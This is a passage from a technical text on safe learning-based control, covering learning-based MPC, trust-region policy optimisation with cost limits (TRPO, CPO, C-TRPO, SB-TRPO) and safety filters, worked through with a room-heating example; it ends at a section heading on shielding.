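Aswani and colleagues compared learning-based MPC on a jet-engine compressor with linear MPC, which uses only the physical model, and nonlinear MPC, which plans with the full equations. They started the engine at an air flow of 0.15, below the operating point of 0.5, and with a pressure only 0.1 above its lower limit. Each controller planned 100 steps ahead. The learning-based controller started with no data and collected measurements while controlling the engine.

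Learning-based MPC reached the operating point faster than linear MPC and performed as well as nonlinear MPC. All the conditions of the safety and stability theorems held, and the engine stayed within its limits. This supports the main practical argument for the method, that a controller using a crude physical model with a learned correction can match one built from detailed equations. But the evidence is one simulated manoeuvre, which the researchers present as an illustration, and they give no figure for the improvement.

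The controller was also too slow for use on an engine. The engine needed a new input every 0.01 seconds, but the controller took 0.9 seconds per decision, which is 90 times too long. Linear and nonlinear MPC, at 0.3 and 0.4 seconds, were too slow as well. All three ran in MATLAB, and faster software or a shorter plan would speed them up. In this test, an engineer who already had accurate nonlinear equations would have gained nothing from the learned correction. Experiments on a quadcopter, covered in the section on real equipment, show that a linear correction can be fast enough for flight.

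### Do limits on the learned model need wider margins?

Aswani and colleagues give a second reason for checking the physical model. If the learned correction can be anything in a set P and the true error can be anything in W, the learned model may be wrong by any combination of the two. A controller that applied the limits to the learned model would have to allow for W plus P, which is larger than W alone. In the room example, a correction of up to 0.2 degrees either way would double the margin for one step from 0.2 to 0.4 degrees.

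The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if the controller uses the same margin for every correction. The controller can adjust the margin instead, because the correction is available when it plans. If the learned model adds 0.15 degrees and the true error is between −0.2 and 0.2, the real temperature is between 0.35 below and 0.05 above the learned prediction. This range is as wide as the original, but shifted.

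The table shows the largest safe input under each approach when the room is 1.8 degrees above its target and the learned correction is 0.15.

| What the check allows for | Largest input |
|---|---|
| Physical model, error of up to 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Learned model, fixed margin of 0.4 | −0.34 |
| Learned model, margin shifted by the known correction | 0.36 |
| Data show that the error is between 0.13 and 0.17 | 0.42 |
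| The error is known to be exactly 0.15 | 0.46 |

With the fixed margin, the controller would have to cool a room that could safely take some heating. The shifted margin gives the same result as the physical model because the correction cancels out. Putting the limits on the learned model therefore has no benefit unless the engineers know something about its accuracy. The wider margin is a problem of one particular design, and the main reason to use two models is to protect against a faulty learned model.

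### Letting data shrink the bound

The fourth row of the table shows the obvious alternative to a fixed W, which is to narrow it using data. If measurements show that the error lies in a narrower range, the controller can use more heating and still be safe. Hewing (2020), in *Predictive Control of Uncertain Systems*, observes that established robust methods often rely on bounds set in advance and make no explicit use of data. He attributes this partly to the fact that most learning methods produce probabilities, while robust control requires a worst case.

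Set-membership estimation, described earlier, avoids this mismatch because it produces sets. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) reviews a 2019 method that combines it with a *homothetic tube*, a margin that keeps its shape along the plan but can change its size. The method retains recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction while the set of possible parameters shrinks. The simplest case, in which A, B and Ω stay the same and W becomes smaller, follows from the proof above. Every margin shrinks or stays the same, so the plan constructed in the proof is still valid. If engineers have to enlarge W, for example because they find a window that doesn't close, that plan may no longer be valid, and there may be no other valid plan.

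*Sub-linear Regret in Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2023) adds deliberate excitation to an adaptive tube method. The resulting method is recursively feasible and has a bound on its regret relative to a controller that knows the true parameters, though the regret bound holds only with a chosen probability.

Another approach puts the limits directly on a learned model and calculates the margin from that model's own uncertainty. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) uses the mean of a Gaussian process to predict the planned states and its uncertainty bound to determine how the tube grows. Suppose a plan for the room passes through two well-measured states, where the bound is 0.05 degrees, and then a poorly measured one, where it is 0.3. With the same feedback as before, the margins would be 0.05, 0.075 and 0.34 degrees, compared with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35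 for a fixed W of 0.2. The controller gets much more freedom near its data, but safety now depends on the kernel, which the earlier section showed can make the bound several times too small.

*End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response* (2026) estimates the margins from measured prediction errors instead of deriving them. It runs the learned model several steps ahead, compares the predictions with what happened, and sets a separate margin for each step of the plan. This suits neural networks that predict from a long history, for which worst-case calculations are difficult. The guarantee is probabilistic, and it becomes less reliable if later operation differs from the calibration data.

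A controller can safely collect data to reduce the error bound only if the initial bound is small enough for a safe design to exist. Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints*, note that robust adaptive methods usually need a stabilising design before learning begins. In the room, no safe design exists for an error bound above 1.2 degrees. If the engineers could only justify a bound of 1.5 degrees, they would first need to find a better model or collect data in some other way.

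Some disturbances, as engineers usually model them, have no upper bound. A Gaussian disturbance, for example, can exceed any W, though only rarely. Hewing describes a scheme for this case that resembles learning-based MPC. It also applies the limits to a separate physical prediction and lets the measurements affect only the cost. However, its physical prediction continues from its own previous value instead of restarting at the measured state, so a large disturbance can't leave the controller without a plan. The real state meets its limits only with a specified probability.

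Shrinking W always gives up some protection. Suppose the engineers conclude from a sunny week that the error is between 0.13 and 0.17, and the controller uses the input of 0.42 from the table. If somebody then switches on a computer and the error rises to 0.2, the room reaches 2.03 degrees. The original bound covered that error. Measurements can safely narrow the uncertainty about a constant, such as the effect of one unit of heating, but the part of W that covers changing conditions should stay as large as those conditions require. A design with two models suits this because the learned model can change at every step, since a mistake in it only reduces performance, while engineers can review each change to W before the controller uses it.

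*Safety-Aware Performance Boosting for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2026) argues that handling safety, stability and performance in one optimisation can be too cautious, regardless of which bound is used. It instead trains the policy separately and checks safety in a filter placed after it. A later section covers this approach.

### Adding the data trust region

The physical check keeps the room safe but doesn't prevent poor plans within the limits, such as the expensive full-power heating in the first section. For this, the controller needs a data trust region too. The learned model makes its predictions at the learned states x̃_i and inputs u_i, so the natural condition is

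(x̃_i, u_i) ∈ D for every step of the plan,

where D is a box, a convex hull or one of the other regions described earlier.

If this condition is a hard limit, the proof no longer holds. The learned states then affect which plans are allowed as well as the cost, and the plan constructed in the proof may leave D. For example, from the target, the corrupted model with a correction of −3 predicts a next deviation between −4 and −2 for every input the equipment can deliver. If D covers deviations from −1 to 1, the optimiser correctly rejects this absurd model's predictions, but it then has no acceptable plan, and the room still needs an input.

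The two safeguards can also conflict when the learned model is accurate. Suppose all the records come from cold days, when the old controller heated with inputs between 0.5 and 1 even in a warm room. At x = 1.8, D requires an input of at least 0.5, while the physical check allows at most 0.36, so no input meets both conditions.

The physical limits have to take priority. One way to ensure this is to soften only the data condition, so that the optimiser may leave D by some amount ε, called a *slack variable*, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Schoellig and colleagues recommend a penalty with a linear and a quadratic term. In a convex problem with a large enough linear term, the plan is the same as under a hard limit whenever that limit can be met, and leaves D only when it can't. This doesn't carry over to a neural network, which usually makes the problem non-convex, and the earlier warning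 about fixed penalties still applies.

The controller can avoid choosing a weight by optimising twice. It first looks for the safe plan that leaves D by the smallest amount, and then for the cheapest safe plan that leaves D by no more than that. In the example with the cold-day records, the first search gives u = 0.36, the closest safe input to the recorded ones. Optimising twice takes extra computing time, and a faster option is to set the correction to zero and drop the data condition whenever the full problem has no solution. The controller then plans with the physical model alone, and the proof guarantees that it finds a plan. Aswani and colleagues' estimator does something similar automatically. Its correction fades to zero away from the data, so it can't predict large, unreal savings there.

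In some systems, the data trust region can be a hard limit. The engineers add it to the limits on the physical model, tighten it in the same way, and compute an invariant set inside it. For the room whose records form the diagonal strip, the data satisfy |x + u| ≤ 0.2, with both variables between −1 and 1. The policy u = −0.8x stays inside this strip for every deviation up to 1, and takes the room to a deviation of at most 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 at the next step. The range from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant set within the data, and the proof applies unchanged as long as the room starts there. The real room then stays near its data as well as within its limits. This design is impossible with the cold-day records, because even their weakest input, 0.5, would eventually heat the room beyond 2 degrees.

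## Limiting how far each training update moves the policy

MPC computes a new plan at every step. Engineers can instead do most of the computing in advance by training a policy, often a neural network. In each round of training, the current policy runs for a while, on the machine or in simulation, and a program uses the recorded data to improve it. Because those data come from the old policy, an update that changes the policy a lot can lead the system into states that the data don't cover, and the predicted improvement may not appear.

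A policy trust region keeps each new policy close to the old one. Unlike a data trust region, it doesn't require the engineer to describe which conditions the data cover.

### Measuring the change with KL divergence

During training, a policy usually chooses its inputs at random from a probability distribution, so that it tries slightly different inputs in the same state. In the room, the input might have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The *KL divergence* of a distribution p from a distribution q is

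D(p‖q) = E_p[log p(u) − log q(u)]

where E_p is the average over inputs drawn from p. It is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows as samples from p become less typical of q. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, give the formula for Gaussian policies. For a single input with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it becomes

D = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (m₁ − m₂)²)/(2σ₂²) − ½

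If the standard deviation σ stays the same, the KL divergence is the squared shift in the mean divided by 2σ². With σ = 0.2, a limit of 0.01 allows the mean to shift by at most 0.2 × √0.02, or about 0.028.

The same limit allows a shift of 0.28 if σ is 2, but only 0.0028 if σ is 0.02. A KL limit therefore does not set a fixed limit in degrees or metres per second, and a noisier policy may move further in one update. KL divergence also depends on the order of the distributions. If the new policy keeps its mean but halves its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1, its divergence from the old policy is 0.32, while the old policy's divergence from the new one is 0.81.

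### A model that holds only near recent trajectories

When a robot pushes a peg into a tight hole, the forces jump each time the peg touches the wall, so a single model of the whole motion is hard to learn. In *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, Levine and Abbeel (2014) instead run the current controller several times and fit a separate linear model to the data from each time step. A standard algorithm for linear systems then computes the best controller for those models.

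The models are valid only near the recorded motions. Suppose the valve on the room's radiator is fully open at u = 1, so larger inputs add no more heat, and the recorded inputs all lie between 0.5 and 0.9. A line fitted to these records correctly gives half a degree of warming per unit of input, but it also predicts that u = 2 will add a full degree, when the radiator can add only half a degree. A program maximizing heat would jump straight to 2. If it could change the input only slightly, it would go just past 1, record less warming than the line predicted, and fit a flatter line next.

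*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation* (2016) explains that without such a limit, the controller can change drastically in one update and visit states where the fitted models are arbitrarily wrong, which makes learning diverge. When the true dynamics are known, a program can calculate the effect of a large change and shrink the change if the cost goes up. Levine and Abbeel consider this impractical on a real system, because testing each change would require new runs, whose results vary by chance.

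They limit the change in the whole trajectory instead. Let τ be a trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and inputs, and let p̂(τ) and p(τ) be the distributions of trajectories under the old and new controllers. The program minimises the expected cost under the condition

D(p(τ)‖p̂(τ)) ≤ ε

This looks difficult to calculate, because a trajectory may contain hundreds of numbers. But the probability of a trajectory is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the probability of each next state given the present state and input, and the probability of each input given the state. Replacing the controller changes only the last kind. The others are the same in p and p̂, so they cancel in log p(τ) − log p̂(τ), which leaves

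D(p(τ)‖p̂(τ)) = Σ_t E[D(p(u_t|x_t)‖p̂(u_t|x_t))]

The sum is over the time steps, and each average is over the states the new controller visits. The cancellation is also exact on a real machine, as long as nobody changes the machine between the two sets of runs. The averages are approximate because the program has to predict the new controller's states with the fitted models.

### Finding the multiplier and adjusting the cap

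To enforce the limit, the program adds the KL divergence to the cost, weighted by a *multiplier* η:

E_p[ℓ(τ)] + η(D(p(τ)‖p̂(τ)) − ε)

Here ℓ is the original cost. Substituting the sum above and dividing by η gives each step the new cost ℓ(x, u)/η − log p̂(u|x), and randomness in the controller lowers the total to be minimised. The second term adds a large cost to inputs that the old controller rarely chose. The same algorithm for linear systems can minimise this new cost, so the program only has to find the right η. It raises η if the resulting controller has moved too far from the old one and lowers η if the controller could move further.

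Suppose the room's old policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the divergence limit ε is 0.01, and the model predicts that each extra unit of heating lowers the cost by 1. For any η, the best new policy keeps the same standard deviation and has a mean of 0.04/η. With η = 1, the mean moves by 0.04 and the divergence is 0.02, twice the limit. With η = 2, the mean moves by 0.02 and the divergence is 0.005. The search settles on η = 1.41, where the mean moves by 0.028 and the divergence is 0.01. Levine and Abbeel stop the search once the divergence is within 10 per cent of ε, which usually takes a few rounds.

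The right value of ε depends on how quickly the models become wrong, which the engineer doesn't know in advance. Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, adjust it after every update by comparing the predicted saving in cost with the actual one. They assume that the predicted saving grows in proportion to ε and that the loss from model error grows with ε². The cap that would have been best for the last update is then

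ε_new = ½ε × predicted saving / (predicted saving − actual saving)

If the model predicted a saving of 10 and the real saving was 8, the cap becomes 2.5 times as large. It stays the same if the real saving was 5, halves if there was no saving, and falls to a quarter of its size if the cost rose by 10. The formula gives no usable value when the real saving matches or exceeds the prediction, so an implementation needs a maximum for that case.

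The same comparison controls how many times the robot repeats the motion before the next update. The program adds one run if the predicted cost is more than one standard deviation from the average measured cost, and removes one if it is within half a standard deviation.

### Early results on robots

In simulation, Levine and Abbeel's method learned to insert pegs, to move an octopus arm with 25 joints and to swim. It needed 20 runs per update, or 5 when it also used data from other time steps and earlier updates to help fit the models. It did better at inserting a peg in three dimensions than a conventional optimiser that had the true equations. The conventional method takes the slope of the dynamics at one point, which is misleading where the peg touches the wall, while a model fitted to several runs averages over both sides of the contact.

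The 2015 experiments used a real PR2, a research robot with two arms. It learned to stack toy bricks, put wooden rings on a peg, attach wheels to a toy aeroplane, insert a shoe tree and screw caps onto bottles. Each controller set the torques of seven joints 20 times per second. Learning a task took 20 to 25 runs and about ten minutes, including three or four minutes of movement.

Levine and colleagues then moved the target without giving the controller its new position. When the target moved one centimetre, the brick and ring controllers succeeded in all their trials, while a preplanned straight-line motion failed all five brick trials. At two centimetres, controllers trained with a fixed target succeeded in three of five brick trials and none of the ring trials. Training with randomly shifted targets raised the number of successes to as many as five for the brick and three for the ring.

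A single controller of this kind works only near one starting position. *Guided policy search* trains several controllers, each for a different starting position, and then trains a neural network to copy them all. It also adjusts the controllers towards the network, so that the network learns from states it will encounter. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (Montgomery and Levine, 2016) simplified this by measuring each controller's KL divergence from the network instead of from the previous controller. In the 2014 and 2015 versions, the network never controls the robot during training. Levine and Abbeel see this as a safety benefit because simple linear controllers are easier to stabilise.

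The experiments measured success and training time. They show that small updates make learning possible with very little data, but they don't test whether the robot stays within safety limits while it learns.

### Trust region policy optimisation

*Trust region policy optimisation* (TRPO) applies the same idea without a dynamics model, and it can train a large neural network directly. It works from the *advantage* A(x, u), which is the extra reward the old policy would collect in total if it applied the input u once in state x and then continued as usual. A program estimates advantages from recorded runs. To predict how well a new policy π would do, it computes the *surrogate objective*

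L(π) = E_old[(π(u|x)/π_old(u|x)) × A(x, u)]

The ratio gives more weight to inputs that the new policy would choose more often. If an input's probability rises from 0.2 under the old policy to 0.3 under the new one, each record with that input counts 1.5 times. However, L still uses the states from the old policy's runs, and the new policy would reach different ones, so L becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

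Milosevic and colleagues give a bound on this error. Let V be a policy's average reward per step, with each later step counting less by a factor γ. Let δ be the average KL divergence between the two policies, and let M be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. Then

V(new) ≥ V(old) + L − (γM/(1 − γ))√(2δ)

The old policy has L = 0, so the best policy within the limit has an L of at least zero, and one exact update can lose at most the last term. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this term is 14M. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and M is 0.05, the bound allows a loss of 0.7, which is most of the range. The bound explains why small updates help, but it guarantees very little with ordinary settings. Lowering δ to 0.0001 would reduce the factor from 14 to 1.4, and M would usually shrink as well, but learning would then take many more updates.

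The program computes each update from the slope of L, written g, and the curvature of the KL divergence, a matrix H. If θ contains the policy's parameters, the update is

θ_new = θ_old + α√(2δ/(gᵀH⁻¹g)) H⁻¹g

with α = 1 at first. Because g and H describe only the immediate surroundings of the old policy, this step may exceed the KL limit. A *line search* therefore measures the divergence on the recorded states and reduces α until it is at most δ.

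If the room's only parameter is its mean input, H is 1/0.2² = 25. The formula then gives a step of 0.028 whether the slope g is 1 or 10, because g appears in both the numerator and the denominator. A greatly exaggerated estimate of the benefit can therefore send the policy in the wrong direction but can't make the step longer. This helps defend against the exploitation of model errors described in the first section.

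The theory also has a version based on the largest KL divergence in any state. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, note that practical programs limit the average over sampled states instead. Suppose one state in a thousand is a room at 1.8 degrees above its target, and an update changes the policy only there. The divergence in that state can be as high as 10 while the average stays at 0.01, and the mean input there can rise by 0.89. If the mean input was zero before, the sunlit room now reaches 2.2 degrees above its target at the next step, which exceeds its temperature limit even though the update satisfies the limit on average divergence.

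### Small steps add up

A divergence of 0.01 applies to a single decision, and these divergences add up over a run. If the policy shifts its mean input by 0.028 in every state and then runs for 100 steps, the sum derived earlier gives a trajectory divergence of 100 × 0.01 = 1. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. By *Pinsker's inequality*, it is at most √(D/2), or 0.71 when D = 1. If the old policy had a 1 per cent chance of an accident during a run, the KL limit alone would allow the new policy a chance of up to 72 per cent.

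The bound is fairly close to the exact total variation distance in this example, which is 0.52 for a constant shift. When the policy's mean follows the rule u = −0.8x, the shift warms the room by only 0.028 degrees in the long run. A long record makes the two policies easy to tell apart, even though the difference has almost no physical effect. For a car close to a wall, a small steering change with the same KL divergence might matter a great deal.

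To limit the divergence over the whole run to 0.01, the engineer would have to set the limit for each step at 0.0001. A limit of 0.01 is much stricter in Levine and Abbeel's method than in TRPO, because their ε covers the whole trajectory, while TRPO's δ is an average per decision.

Changes also accumulate from one update to the next. Suppose the room is 1.8 degrees above its target and the sun adds its usual 0.15. Any heating input above 0.46 then takes the room past its limit, and successive updates that each increase the heating can raise the input above that value.

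| Updates | Mean input | Chance of passing 2 degrees at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.57 | 70% |

Every update in the table is within the limit of 0.01. But after 20 updates, the divergence from the original policy is 4 rather than 0.2, because divergence grows with the square of the distance. The first row also shows that the random noise needed for learning can break the limit before any update.

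### Adding a limit on expected cost

TRPO accounts for danger only through lower reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) adds a separate safety limit, motivated by cases such as an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or hurt people nearby while learning. The designer assigns each step a *cost*, for example 1 whenever the room is outside its limits and 0 otherwise, and the policy must keep the expected total cost below a chosen value b. Researchers call a problem with this kind of limit a *constrained Markov decision process*.

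Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) estimates the change in cost with a second surrogate, which uses the same records as L but with cost advantages. *TRC* (2023) describes each update as maximising L under two conditions: the current expected cost plus its predicted change must not exceed the limit b, and the average KL divergence must not exceed δ. If the room's policy now spends 0.3 steps per run outside its limits and b is 0.5, the predicted increase in cost can be at most 0.2.

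The cost surrogate has the same kind of error as the reward surrogate, so the real expected cost can exceed the limit by up to (γM/(1 − γ))√(2δ), with M now calculated from cost advantages. This bound holds only if the estimates are exact. Milosevic and colleagues observe that CPO tends to swing back and forth across the limit in practice. Its cost estimates are noisy, and the cost condition doesn't affect the updates until the policy is close to the limit.

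If no policy within the KL limit meets the cost limit, CPO switches to a recovery step, which reduces cost and ignores reward. Kanwar and colleagues argue that this can leave training stuck. Recovery may end with a policy that is safe because it does hardly anything, and reaching a more useful policy may require intermediate policies with slightly higher costs, which CPO does not allow.

### C-TRPO and sTRPO

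Milosevic and colleagues' method, C-TRPO, makes the policy slow down before it reaches the cost limit. They add a term to the KL divergence that grows as the predicted cost approaches the limit, so the trust region becomes narrower on that side. If s is the remaining margin below the cost limit and a is the predicted increase in cost, the added term is

a − (s − a) ln(s/(s − a))

multiplied by a weight β, which they set to 1. For any predicted increase larger than s, they define the term as infinite.

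With a total limit of 0.01, this term allows a cost increase of at most 0.44 when the margin is 10, 0.14 when it is 1, and 0.04 when it is 0.1. CPO could use the whole margin in one update if the KL limit allowed it. C-TRPO's term also allows this very close to the cost limit, when the margin is 0.01 or less.

If the program could calculate the costs and divergences exactly, every policy in such a trust region would meet the cost limit, but it estimates them from a finite number of runs, so some policies still exceed the limit. When that happens, C-TRPO makes the same kind of recovery step as CPO, but continues until the expected cost is below 80 per cent of the limit, so that the next update doesn't immediately cross it again. Milosevic and colleagues also prove that the set of safe policies is invariant if updates are infinitely small and use exact gradients. Policies in this set have a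 low enough *average* cost, but unlike the invariant sets used in MPC, the set doesn't guarantee that a particular state has a safe input.

They compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. Four tasks reward a walking or running robot for distance but penalise high speed, and four reward a vehicle for reaching goals or driving round a circle while avoiding unsafe states. They trained each method five times per task, for 10 million steps each time. They measured *cost regret*, the sum over all updates of the amount by which the expected cost exceeded its limit. The table compares C-TRPO with CPO and with P3O, which subtracts a penalty for estimated violations from the reward.

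| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 1,324 | 244 | 11 |
| Half-cheetah, speed | 1,142 | 105 | 228 |
| Humanoid, speed | 117 | 186 | 0 |
| Hopper, speed | 3,568 | 1,056 | 14 |
| Racing car, circle | 2,247 | 1,466 | 1,368 |
| Point robot, reach goal | 2,532 | 2,460 | 1,215 |
| Point robot, push box | 2,701 | 2,626 | 832 |
| Car, press button | 6,067 | 6,300 | 12,134 |

C-TRPO has much less cost regret than CPO on three speed tasks and clearly less on the racing task. On the other four tasks, the difference is small compared with the spread between runs. C-TRPO still had less cost regret when Milosevic and colleagues gave CPO the same recovery rule and removed it from C-TRPO, so the longer recovery doesn't explain all of the reduction.

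They attribute P3O's low figures to a wide safety margin that reduces its reward. Their results support this on the racing task, where P3O earned 0.9 and C-TRPO 30.3, and on the goal task, where P3O earned 5.7 and C-TRPO 20.9. But on the speed tasks P3O earned about as much as C-TRPO or slightly more, and it had less cost regret on three of the four. P3O's penalty method is therefore also worth trying when the constraint is a simple speed limit.

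C-TRPO also does not reliably end with a policy that meets the limit. Kanwar and colleagues give the benchmark's usual cost limit as 25. C-TRPO's average over all eight tasks was within that limit, but its final costs were 27 for pushing the box, 30 for reaching the goal and 37 for pressing the button. In another test, on the ant, cost regret rose as the researchers added noise to the cost estimates.

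*Safe, Trust Region Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes another variant, sTRPO, which trains a second policy to find dangerous behaviour. Each update to the main policy then reduces its overlap with this unsafe one. Engineers can train the unsafe policy in simulation, so the real machine doesn't have to perform the dangerous behaviour. The paper reports significantly fewer violations than seven other methods on Safety Gymnasium, with competitive rewards. Violations still occur, and the method can only avoid dangers that the unsafe policy has found.

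### Expected cost and hard limits

An expected cost can be low because every run is nearly safe or because disasters are rare. If a collision has a cost of 100 and nothing else has a cost, a policy that collides in one run in a hundred has an expected cost of 1, the same as a policy with a cost of 1 in every run. The *conditional value at risk* used in *TRC* distinguishes these policies by averaging the cost over only the worst runs. Over the worst 5 per cent, the first policy has an average cost of 20, while the second still has 1. Conditional value at risk therefore measures rare disasters better than expected cost does, though it is still an average.

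Cost regret has the same limitation. P3O's cost regret of zero for the humanoid means that its expected cost was within the limit at every update. Its final policy still had an average cost of 4.2 per run, so the robot did exceed its speed limit.

Kanwar and colleagues argue that a positive cost limit suits things like battery use or wear, where some cost is acceptable, but makes no sense for collisions, so they set the limit to zero. Since costs can't be negative, an expected cost of exactly zero means the probability of any violation is also zero, which makes the limit on average cost a hard limit.

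To avoid getting stuck, Kanwar and colleagues' method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction possible within the KL limit. Suppose the best step for safety would lower the cost by 4, the best step for reward would raise it by 1, and the required share is 75 per cent. SB-TRPO then combines 80 per cent of the first step with 20 per cent of the second, which lowers the predicted cost by the required 3 and uses the rest of the update for reward. They report that it achieves the best balance of safety and reward on Safety Gymnasium tasks.

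Setting the cost limit to zero gives training the right goal, but it doesn't make training safe. SB-TRPO deliberately allows policies with a positive cost on the way to a better policy. Test runs also can't confirm that the goal has been reached. After 1,000 independent runs without a violation, a violation probability of 0.3 per cent per run is consistent with the results at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

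If a machine could hurt someone, engineers should therefore train its policy in simulation or check every input before the machine applies it. The policy trust region still helps because it keeps the surrogate useful and stops one bad estimate from ruining the policy, but the hard limit has to come from the check. In the room at 1.8 degrees, a check against the physical model would reduce any input above 0.36 to 0.36, and the room would stay below 2 degrees after the twentieth update as well as the first.

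## Checking a trained policy's actions before they are applied

A safety filter is a program between the trained policy and the machine. At each step the policy proposes an input, and the filter searches for the input closest to it that still leaves a safe backup plan. If the proposed input already leaves one, the filter passes it on unchanged. Suppose the room is 1.5 degrees above its target and the policy proposes full heating, u = 2. The physical model predicts 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.35 degrees above target, but the tightened limit for the next step is 1.8. The filter reduces the input to 0.9, which lowers the prediction to 1.8. With sunshine, the room actually reaches 1.95.

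A filter uses the same safety conditions as learning-based MPC, but instead of predicting performance, it only measures how far the applied input is from the proposed one. It therefore works with any policy, however it was trained. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) points out that the proposals could even come from a learner driver.

### The predictive safety filter

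Their *predictive safety filter* searches for the backup plan by optimisation. Let u_L be the input that the policy proposes and u_0, …, u_(N−1) the inputs of a plan with N steps. The filter minimises

‖u_L − u_0‖

under these conditions:

- The plan starts at the measured state, and the model f predicts each later state, so x̄_0 = x and x̄_(i+1) = f(x̄_i, u_i).
- Every planned state and input meets its tightened limits.
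- At every planned state and input, the model's uncertainty fits within an allowance E_i, which the designer fixes in advance.
- The last state lies in a terminal safe set, where a known controller can keep the system within its limits for ever.

Only u_0 appears in the objective. The other inputs form the backup plan, which the machine normally doesn't carry out because the filter replans at the next step. The condition on uncertainty works like a data trust region by keeping the plan away from states where the model is too uncertain for the margins to cover its errors.

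The horizon N only has to be long enough for the system to reach safety. For example, a car needs only a short plan to brake to a low speed, while comfortable driving requires looking much further ahead, which the learned policy can do (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019, *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*). A horizon that is too short makes the filter needlessly strict. Suppose the terminal set contains only states in which the car is stopped, the brakes can slow the car at up to 5 metres per second squared, and the filter plans 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The car can then lose at most 10 metres per second within the plan, so at 20 metres per second the filter finds no backup plan, even on an empty road. Stopping from that speed takes at least 40 steps.

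### When the solver finds no plan

The recursive feasibility proof for learning-based MPC relied on an invariant terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger require less. Their terminal controller must keep the system within its limits, but it may leave the terminal set while doing so. This makes the set easier to design, but the filter may then find a plan at one step and none at the next. Their algorithm deals with this as follows:

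1. Solve the problem with the full horizon N. If there is a solution, apply its first input.
2. If there is none, shorten the horizon by the number of steps since the last success and solve again.
3. If N steps have passed since the last success, use the terminal controller until the full problem has a solution again.

If the model is exact, the second step always has a solution, because the rest of the last successful plan is itself a solution. By the third step, that plan has brought the system into the terminal set.

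This doesn't help if the solver crashes or runs out of time, since the second step needs the solver too. An implementation should therefore store the last successful plan and apply it directly. If the model is inexact, it also needs the feedback assumed in calculating the margins. In the room, suppose the filter has just applied 0.9 and stored a backup plan with no heating, with predicted temperatures of 1.8, 1.62 and 1.46 degrees. The sun warms the room to 1.95 degrees, and the solver freezes. The controller corrects the stored input of zero by −0.8 × 0.15 = −0.12, and the room goes to 1.85. The next correction is −0.18, and the room goes to 1.72. When the plan runs out, the controller switches to the rule u = −0.8x, which brings the room towards 0.3 degrees.

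### Barrier functions and reachability

A *control barrier function* replaces the backup plan with a single number, b(x), which is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter picks the nearest input that satisfies

b(x_next) ≥ b(x) − α(b(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) never greater than r. The right-hand side is then never negative in the safe set, so the system cannot leave.

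For the room, b could be 2 − |x|, the distance to the nearer limit. Let α(b) = ab, where a is a number between 0 and 1, and allow for an error of 0.2 in the next temperature. At x = 1.5 the distance is 0.5. With a = 1 the temperature may move all of that distance toward the limit in one step, and the largest input is 0.9, as before. With a = 0.5 it may move half the distance, and the largest input is 0.4. With a = 0.2 the largest input is 0.1. A small value of a makes the temperature approach the limit gradually, but the filter intervenes more often.

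The function must be chosen so that every safe state has an input that meets the condition. For the car driving at a wall, the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance is a valid barrier function, but the distance alone is not. If the wall is 30 metres away and the car needs 40 metres to stop, b is −10, which correctly marks the state as unsafe. Such a formula is much harder to find for a walking robot. Schoellig and colleagues note that barrier functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems and usually describe only part of the largest safe set.

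*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the largest safe set, at least approximately. A program divides the state space into a grid and marks every point that breaks a limit. It then works backwards, marking each point from which some disturbance leads to a marked point whatever input the controller chooses. The points still unmarked at the end are safe. This gives a value at each grid point, which a filter can use as it would a barrier function.

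The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the room needs 100 points, a race car with five state variables needs 10 billion, and a walking robot with 17 would need 10³⁴. This growth is the main argument for predictive filters. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018), a later version of Wabersich and Zeilinger's paper, also notes their drawback, which is that they must solve an optimisation problem at every step.

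*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues, 2026) moves that optimisation to the design stage, because solving it online is often too slow for machines that need frequent new inputs. The method uses MPC offline to compute the *feasible state-action space*, which contains every combination of state and input from which the system can stay within its limits. During training and operation, the filter projects each proposed input onto this set. For the room, the set contains all pairs where |x| and |u| are at most 2 and |0.9x + 0.5u| is at most 1.8, so at x = 1.5 it allows any input from −2 to 0.9.

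They report safe exploration and stable learning on a laboratory device with one degree of freedom. Such a device has two state variables, position and speed, and perhaps one input, so a table with 100 values for each has a million entries. A robot arm with six joints has 12 state variables and 6 inputs, so a table with the same resolution would have 10³⁶ entries. The method therefore suits small, fast machines. Its guarantee also depends on the mathematical model used in the offline computation, and engineers have to repeat that computation if they change the model or its error bound.

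### Shielding and the Simplex architecture

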